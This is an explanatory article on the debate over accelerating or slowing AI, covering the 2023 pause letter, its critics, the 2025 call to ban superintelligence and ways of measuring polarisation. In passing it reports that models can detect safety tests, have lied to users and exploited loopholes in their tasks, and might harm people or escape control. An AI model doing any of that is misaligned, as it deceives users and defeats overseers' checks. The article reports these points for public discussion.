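# Accelerate or restrain AI? How expert and public opinion divides

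## What the dispute is about and how polarisation is measured

The debate over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether companies should build more capable AI systems faster, at the present rate, more slowly, or not at all. It became a public argument in 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause. By late 2026 it had drawn in the president of the United States, the heads of the leading AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees.

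The systems in question are AI models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, images and computer code instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train a model by running this material through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The most capable models at a given time are called "frontier" models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

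Few organisations can afford this work, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with backing from banks, venture capital and government agencies. He sees a similar development in China, where the state puts vast resources into AI.

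### What could go faster or slower

"Slow down AI" can mean slowing the training of more capable models, their release, or their use in a particular field. Luisa Rodriguez, who favours a slowdown, points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today.

Even a limit on training can take different forms. Under the checkpoint system that Rodriguez describes, companies build freely until a model shows a dangerous capability, such as advanced hacking skills, and must then prove that they can control it before they make it stronger. Under a speed limit, governments cap the computing power used to train any one model and raise the cap slowly. Checkpoints depend on safety tests, which models can often detect. A cap becomes less restrictive even if governments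 don't raise it, because engineers learn to build stronger models with the same computing power.

Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it, because a company can keep a trained model in-house. In September 2026, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model keeps it from most people who would misuse it, but someone could still steal it, and the company could still use it to build its next model.

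Use lags well behind both. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) reports that in 2025, 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function, but generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of total working hours. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the firm Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so slower frontier development need not slow adoption.

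One person can therefore want restraint at one stage and acceleration at another, as Amodei does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for government power to block frontier models that fail safety tests, but he also worries that medical regulators will hold back treatments that AI helps to discover. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems. He wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulation in place of some slow experiments, once it works. He says he entered AI to speed up biomedicine.

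The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor lean the other way at both stages. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the making of products, and both from adoption and wider diffusion, which they expect to take decades where the impact is greatest. They oppose drastic restrictions on development but insist on rules for high-stakes uses. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They also take seriously the complaint that existing rules for high-risk AI are too onerous. A poll that asked Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor whether AI should go "faster or slower" would not capture most of what they disagree about.

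### Five positions

Most participants stand near one of five positions.

- *Accelerate.* Accelerationists favour faster AI development, or at least oppose measures meant to slow it. As Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* outlines their view, any brake on progress costs lives that technology would have saved, and if the United States slows down, China wins. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) counts Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump among the opponents of a slowdown.
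- *Develop freely but regulate uses.* On this view governments should leave the building and release of models largely alone and set rules where AI does consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, come close to it: they argue against restricting what companies may release and for resilience, meaning stronger defences in society against misuse.
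- *Pace.* Supporters of pacing want to slow the most advanced development deliberately without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), two months after 1,171 employees of AI companies, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need.
- *Pause or prohibit.* Some people want a temporary halt to certain training, as the 2023 letter did: it asked for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Others want a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.
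- *Reject the question.* For the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, talk of hypothetical future machines pushes existing problems into the background, among them discrimination by algorithms, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies, as Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports. She told Amy Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that AI companies ought to face liability under existing laws.

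These positions can't be ranked simply from fast to slow. Gebru and the accelerationists disagree about almost everything, yet both suspect that the companies' warnings serve regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to govern. Asianet Newsable reports that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, backs outside scrutiny of AI companies but opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the people who want to slow down include at least two groups with incompatible demands.

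### Disagreement, polarisation, sorting and dislike

Reports on the debate often call it polarised when they mean only that people disagree. *Disagreement* is any spread of views in a group. *Polarisation* is a spread in which views gather at opposite ends with few people in the middle, or a movement towards that pattern over time. *Partisan sorting* happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of people in the other camp, however far apart the two camps' opinions are.

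Suppose two groups of twenty people answer the question "How fast should AI development go?" on a scale from 1 (much slower) through 3 (as now) to 5 (much faster). In group A everyone answers 3. In group B ten people answer 1 and ten answer 5. Both groups average 3, so reporting only the averages would make them look identical, even though only group B is polarised.

If the ten people at 1 in group B all belong to one party and the ten at 5 to another, the group is sorted as well as polarised. If each camp contains five members of each party, the group is polarised but not sorted. Sorting can also occur without polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, illustrates this with a population whose views cluster around the middle while its two parties sit on different sides of that middle. Measuring affective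 polarisation requires a separate question about how people feel towards the other side, because the members of group A might loathe one another over party politics and still agree on AI.

The level of polarisation also depends on whose opinions are measured. Political scientists distinguish elite polarisation, among politicians, activists and prominent journalists, from mass polarisation, among the general public. Starnini and colleagues note studies that found high elite polarisation but limited mass polarisation, so a heated argument between chief executives is not evidence about voters' opinions.

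### A simple measure and its weakness

There is a simple way to put a number on polarisation. Code the answers as numbers and take their average. Square each person's distance from that average, then average the squares; the result is the variance. Finally, divide by the largest variance that the scale allows. If the lowest possible answer is $m$ and the highest is $M$, the score is

$$P = \frac{\text{variance}}{(M-m)^2/4}.$$

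The largest variance occurs when half the group sits at each end. To see why, take any answer $x$. It lies between $m$ and $M$, so $(x-m)(M-x)$ is never negative. Averaging that product over the group shows that the variance can't exceed $(\mu-m)(M-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's average, and this is greatest when $\mu$ lies exactly halfway. $P$ is therefore 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when two equal camps occupy the extremes. Unanimity scores 0 even if everyone wants AI development to stop: an extreme consensus is still a consensus. ($P$ is the square of a measure that Starnini and colleagues give, the normalised standard deviation.)

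In a poll with three answers, if a share $s$ of respondents answers "slower", a share $f$ answers "faster" and the rest answer "as now", then $P = s + f - (f-s)^2$. A result of 60 per cent slower, 30 per cent as now and 10 per cent faster gives $P = 0.7 - 0.25 = 0.45$.

But the score depends on how many answers the question offers. A group spread evenly over all the options scores 0.67 on a three-option question, 0.5 on five options and 0.4 on eleven. Starnini and colleagues suggest the even spread as a sensible dividing line between consensus and polarisation, so that line also depends on the number of options. The table shows five invented groups of twenty people. The last column gives the score if the pollster merges "much" and "somewhat", leaving only "slower", "as now" and "faster".

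| Group | Much slower | Somewhat slower | As now | Somewhat faster | Much faster | Score, five options | Score, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Group E consists of people with mild views on either side. It looks fairly united when a question has five answer options and as divided as a group can be when it has three, though nobody has changed their mind. Group D is more polarised than Group E with five options but less polarised with three. Scores are therefore comparable only between questions with the same number of options, and preferably the same wording.

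Another weakness is that the five-option score can fall when many people would say polarisation has increased. D has a large middle and two fringes, while E has two tight camps, yet E's score is half of D's. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) raises this objection to variance in general, because variance can fall when people cluster more tightly within camps.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to variance. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) compares several of them across the possible ways of distributing 100 people over five answers. One of these alternatives was fitted statistically to experts' ratings of how polarised example distributions look. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any single measure will become standard, because scholars agree on the two extreme cases but not on how to rank the distributions between them. Variance has the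 advantage that anyone can calculate it from published percentages, but it is safest to read it alongside those percentages, which show whether the middle is empty.

### Who counts as an expert

Comparing experts with the public requires a rule for who counts as an expert, and people in this dispute disagree about that rule. Building AI, forecasting its effects and judging policy are different skills. Someone who can train a frontier model knows what such models do and how quickly they improve, and may see unreleased ones months before outsiders can. Forecasting their effects also takes knowledge of how earlier technologies spread and a habit of checking old predictions against what happened. Judging a proposed pause takes a view on whether governments could enforce it, what rivals would do during it and who would be harmed. That judgement also depends partly on values, and a computer science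 degree doesn't give anyone special authority on those.

People skilled at building AI still disagree about it. Jedlička names Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as prominent AI experts whose outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same family of methods. Jedlička attributes the wider disagreement partly to financial interests and partly to background, psychology and ideology. Financial interests can favour either faster or slower development. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, while Mikhailov told PYMNTS that a slowdown would suit AI companies that have expensive models to pay off.

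In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, their newsletter's index, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probability estimates for existential risk from AI (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, asking more AI researchers for estimates won't help policymakers much.

How experts are selected can even change what the controversy appears to be about. For *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) asked experts in Britain, France, Germany and Canada which developments in AI research had been most controversial over the previous ten years. They consulted computer scientists separately from specialists in "AI and society" because they found that the two communities were largely separate. They recruited the second group mainly through conferences, festivals and public forums, and deliberately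 included artists and activists as well as academics and policy specialists. Of 579 people invited, 127 replied. Many pointed to particular incidents, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, while the arrival of ChatGPT brought broader and more abstract worries. A survey of authors at machine-learning conferences would reach few of these people, but their answers would also reveal little about what the builders of frontier models expect.

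## The 2023 pause letter, the replies to it and the 2025 call for a ban

Warnings that people might lose control of AI long came mostly from outside the field, and most leading researchers thought them alarmist. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had drawn up safety rules for recombinant DNA research in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panellists doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or a large-scale loss of human control. Some of them wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Five years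 later Selman, the panel's co-chair, told an audience in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Others continued to dismiss the warnings. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorted the dismissals into six categories and included many of the objections that critics later raised against the pause letter.

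### What the letter asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up (Fortune, 2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

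The signatories argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the better justified that confidence had to be. The institute added that OpenAI itself had foreseen a time for independent review and for limits on the growth of computing power, and the signatories thought that time had come.

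During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. Governments would set up regulators, rules on liability and a way of tracking large stocks of computing power. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months would not be enough for all this, and explained that it hoped to build political will and get competing companies to coordinate.

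The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The early list included people who had never signed, because someone had added their names maliciously. The institute acknowledged that the real signatories did not all share its views.

The letter did not specify how to decide which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute then proposed a workable proxy, the amount of computation in a training run, so that a pause would apply above some threshold.

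No major laboratory paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment at first, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. The institute believed that the companies would privately have liked a pause but kept going only because their competitors did. Musk's conduct fits that account. He later founded the AI company xAI and, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him anyway.

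### Exaggerated risks and lost benefits

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause in an April 2023 online conversation, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng had sat on the 2009 panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

LeCun held that human-level AI was a long way off. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet engineers still had no fully self-driving car. Chatbots had trained on something like a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, and they still produced convincing nonsense. He therefore thought designing safety measures for superhuman machines was premature, like designing seatbelts before anyone has built a car. He also thought people clever enough to build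 superintelligence would very probably be able to give it good objectives. He saw no reason for a machine to want to dominate anyone, since he believed only social species have that drive. The institute had offered the 1975 rules on DNA research as a precedent, but Ng rejected the comparison because governments can make companies switch off their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped pathogen.

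Ng's argument about timing has aged badly. He spoke of 30 or 50 more years of progress before there might be human-level AI. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and Amodei says models now write most of the code at major AI companies. The seatbelt argument is flawed even on a long timeline because, as Yampolskiy had pointed out two years earlier, safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them.

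LeCun's confidence about objectives faces a technical difficulty because developers do not write a goal into a modern model. As Scher and colleagues explain, an automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to install a chosen goal. Models have lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Even without an urge to dominate, a system might harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or to stop them from building a competitor.

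Ng and LeCun's practical objections hold up better. Ng thought that fiercely competing laboratories would never stop voluntarily and that a pause imposed by government would be worse. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes him calling the proposal "a terrible idea" for that reason. In his newsletter *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), Ng also complained that a pause would slow valuable innovations and that six months would make little difference to a process lasting decades.

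Those last two complaints conflict. A six-month pause on training leaves GPT-4 and every product already on sale in use, so people lose only half a year of whatever the next models would have added. If the pause is too short to matter for safety, it also delays few benefits, and a pause long enough to solve the safety problem would delay far more. The letter's supporters face the same trade-off, because the version of their proposal that gave up the fewest benefits was also the least likely to work.

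LeCun proposed instead that governments regulate AI products, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, and leave research and development alone. But he said in the same conversation that OpenAI was doing product development and no longer research. On his own account, it's unclear that training GPT-4's successor deserved the protection he wanted for science. His rule would apply only when a company offered the product to the public, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

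### Present harms

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a fourth author that criticised large language models. In a statement published by the research institute DAIR on 31 March (DAIR, 2023), the four objected that the letter addressed none of the damage AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, a surge of synthetic media that reproduces systems of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

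They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" treats software as an agent and so takes attention away from the people who build and sell it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the moderators who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering outputs. They disliked the letter's suggestion that society should use the time to "adapt", because they saw the race as a series of business decisions that regulation could change.

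The Future of Life Institute replied that people can be concerned about both present and future harms. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and the letter had also asked for liability rules, auditing and watermarks that identify synthetic media. DAIR's reply agreed with several of these requests but objected to the letter's emphasis. The objection rests on the empirical claim that attention to extinction crowds out attention to discrimination and labour conditions, on which neither side produced evidence.

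This answer does not rebut one part of the present-harms reply, that the pause exempted every system already in use. Six months without a stronger model would change nothing for someone whose work a company has taken without payment, or whom a facial recognition system has wrongly identified. So a person can accept everything in the letter about future danger and still think its main demand did not address the harms they face.

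### The near-term and long-term camps

By the summer, people had split into two camps over whether to focus on AI's present risks or its existential ones. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) uses as his main example a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editors called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and suggested that they benefited technology firms. Price calls the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction". His first response to the editorial is that governance has to deal with both kinds of risk and that decisions made now constrain later ones.

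Price's main argument is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit for a risk that threatens the whole species. To dismiss existential risk from AI, a critic would have to be confident that it lies below some such figure. Ng and LeCun gave reasons for thinking disaster unlikely, but those reasons don't come close to justifying that much confidence.

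A familiar objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a bigger catastrophe. Price answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Price holds that decision-makers must work with rough estimates when they can't avoid a choice. That seems right for cheap measures, such as research and monitoring, but is less persuasive for expensive ones. The principle itself also only requires people to take a risk seriously, not to pause.

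Price also relies on the claim that wrongly ignoring a warning about extinction would do vastly more harm than wrongly heeding it. Accelerationists argue that heeding a false warning would do more harm than Price assumes.

### The moral cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made that case in October 2023 in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and diseases that medicine cannot yet cure. He therefore writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. His economic argument is that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology.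 He adds that most of the gain goes to the public, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value they create.

His best example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology's promoters should show it to be safe before anyone uses it widely, for stopping the reactors that could have replaced fossil fuels. Whatever one thinks of his history, the example illustrates the fair point that restraint also has victims, who are hard to see because nobody can name them. The pause letter's precedents don't answer this point, because none of them (human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics) promised benefits across a whole economy.

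*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a related online movement with a stranger foundation in thermodynamics. Its pseudonymous co-founder, beff, argues in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing this, and that people should therefore help the process along. In an argument closer to ordinary economics, beff adds that regulators work with crude models of a system too complex to predict, and that their rules reduce variety. By a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, so less variety means slower adaptation.

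The thermodynamic argument fails as ethics because nobody has a reason to want an outcome just because physics favours it. Physics also favours the spread of cancers. The appeal to Fisher doesn't fully support its author's conclusion either. Selection improves whatever it rewards, which may or may not be good for people. It also works by discarding failures, so it can't work if the first serious failure destroys everyone.

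Andreessen names two e/acc accounts among his "patron saints", but he and the movement disagree on a basic point. He insists that the machines work for humans, while the movement, in its notes, claims no particular allegiance to biological life and looks forward to intelligence moving into other materials.

The claim about lives deserves some arithmetic. Suppose AI would prevent $D$ deaths a year and a pause delays this by $t$ years. In a world of $N$ people, and counting only those alive now, the pause saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

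$$\frac{D\,t}{N}.$$

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month pause would lead to 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented. That is 0.0375 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so the pause would need to lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in 2,700 to offset those deaths. A thirty-year ban would have to lower it by 2.25 percentage points. These inputs are invented, but they show that even if Andreessen's premise is true, the outcome also depends on how large the danger is and whether a pause would reduce it. He writes almost nothing about either in his manifesto, where he lists "existential risk" as an enemy along with sustainability and "tech ethics". A critic in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused him of fighting a strawman, since few people oppose technology as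 such.

A simpler objection to the word "murder" is that if delaying a life-saving invention is murder, so is funding a messaging app with money that could have gone to vaccines.

### Rivals and China

Many critics objected that others would keep developing AI during a pause. The technology investor Daniel Petre, quoted in Fortune, asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese or the Russians would stop. The institute replied that nobody wins by building a system they can't control, and that six months is not long enough for others to catch up.

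The second reply does not stay valid for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. On that estimate, a unilateral pause of the length the letter proposed would have used up the whole lead. But the letter asked all key actors to take part, so the important question is whether a joint pause could hold.

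Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that it could. (Two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute.) In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. In a simplified version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0 and catastrophe $-C$. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and two states that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. One state's expected results are then as follows.

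| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15*C*, that is, when *C* is above about 2.3. Below that value, each state races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics have in mind. When *C* is above that value, a joint pause is stable because neither state gains by breaking it.

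But the right-hand column shows that, in this simple version, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing, however terrible the catastrophe. A severe catastrophe therefore makes the problem one of trust rather than removing it. In the full model, however, a state pauses even while its rival races if the catastrophe would be severe enough. When one state is well ahead, though, it may prefer to pause while the one behind takes the chance to race. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, and that self-interest would not be enough without a way to verify compliance. The claim that China would never stop is therefore too strong, but advocates of a pause need to explain how each side would know what the other was doing.

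### Agreeing on the risk but not the remedy

On 30 May 2023, ten weeks after the date on the pause letter, the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed the pause letter. The warning, as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Meta's leaders had not signed it.

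The difference between the two texts explains who signed each. The pause letter specified an action, a date and who had to act, a group that included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The extinction statement deliberately commits its signatories to nothing in particular. Its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, presents it as a way to "open up discussion" of risks that people find hard to raise. It succeeded, since after May 2023 nobody could plausibly say that only outsiders worried about extinction.

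People who believe that AI might kill everyone can still disagree about how to make that less likely, so the statement should not be read as support for a pause. Scher and colleagues list several approaches that others have proposed: license and regulate developers, give defenders early access to powerful tools, merge the competing efforts into one international project, race ahead while slowing down opponents, or prevent superintelligence altogether. Licensing developers and preventing superintelligence are forms of restraint, while racing ahead is close to the opposite. Amodei, who runs a company that builds frontier models, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent, but he rejects a pause in favour of pacing.

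People who disagree about the risk can also agree on a remedy. Asked why his old friend Bengio had signed the pause letter, LeCun said the reason was political, because Bengio thinks it is intrinsically bad for companies to control such a technology for profit. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and misuse, so people who don't fear rogue machines might want one too. In 2023 a group of doctors separately called for a moratorium. The number of signatures on either kind of document tells us little about what the signatories would vote for next.

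### The case for regulating uses and building resilience

American Affairs' *Common Sense on AI* (2023) judged that experts' response to the pause letter "could not have been more polarized". Open letters are poor evidence for that, because they record only the people who agree with a fixed text. People with moderate views seldom organise one, but nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of the AAAI did, including seven who had sat on the 2009 panel. They acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy and misuse, and asked governments to regulate applications "insightfully" and companies to open their models to university researchers. They did not mention a pause.

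Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* made the fullest argument for a position of this sort. It contrasts nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful models, with resilience, which accepts that capable models will spread.

They prefer resilience partly because some dangers are easier to detect outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider can check evidence such as the sender's record and the links in the message, so defences against phishing belong there. The same holds for software security, where defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Enforcing nonproliferation would have to become steadily more intrusive as the knowledge needed to build models spreads and computing gets cheaper. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent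 on a few companies, so that one failure of security or judgement could do damage everywhere. They advise governments to favour policies that help whether or not the alarming forecasts come true, and to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty.

This is a better argument than LeCun's, because it explains why use is the right place to regulate. It still depends on dangers arriving slowly and on a small scale. Resilience improves as people learn from failures, much as LeCun described driving becoming safer through better brakes, seatbelts and traffic signals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that pattern to continue because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology, as factory owners did with electricity. The people who want restraint worry that AI systems could break this pattern by speeding up AI research inside a laboratory, where no customer, hospital or regulator has to adopt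 anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative. If they are right, limits on development have large drawbacks and little benefit. But if such a loss did happen, there might be no chance to learn from it and improve the safeguards.

### The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. This demand is narrower than the pause letter's because it covers only superintelligence, but it goes much further by seeking a prohibition rather than a pause.

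The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training any system stronger than GPT-4. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence only, with no end date.

Its signatories were further apart politically. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser on AI to the Pope, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and put their number at over 50,000. The institute's own count later reached 134,015. The list shows that prominent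 people had not divided by party on this question. It doesn't show whether voters had, though the institute released a poll with the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement.

The statement's meaning depends mostly on its two conditions, and both are vague. The text does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how broad it must be. Because researchers such as Bengio and LeCun disagree about the basics, a strict reading could keep the prohibition in place forever. Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a milder policy than "prohibition" suggests, and other signatories may have wanted the stronger one. LeCun's seatbelt argument is also stronger here than before, because scientists may find it hard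 to agree that superintelligence is controllable without building and testing systems quite close to it.

Most of the published criticism concerned feasibility, according to Roussel and colleagues. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to a unilateral ban, but the statement does not specify which countries would take part.

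Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, describe what a prohibition by treaty might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above $10^{24}$ computing operations and monitors runs above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Some research on AI algorithms would become illegal, because better algorithms achieve more with the same chips.

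By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation to train as the ceiling would allow. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, so a safe limit has to be well below the best guess. Developers could keep existing models in use but could not train new ones on today's scale. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence this way would therefore also halt most frontier development, which some signatories who wanted controllable AI tools for medicine and science may not have expected. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

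## The 2026 calls for a slowdown from inside AI companies

None of the heads of the three leading AI companies signed the pause letter in 2023. By September 2026 all three supported slower development, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter of their own.

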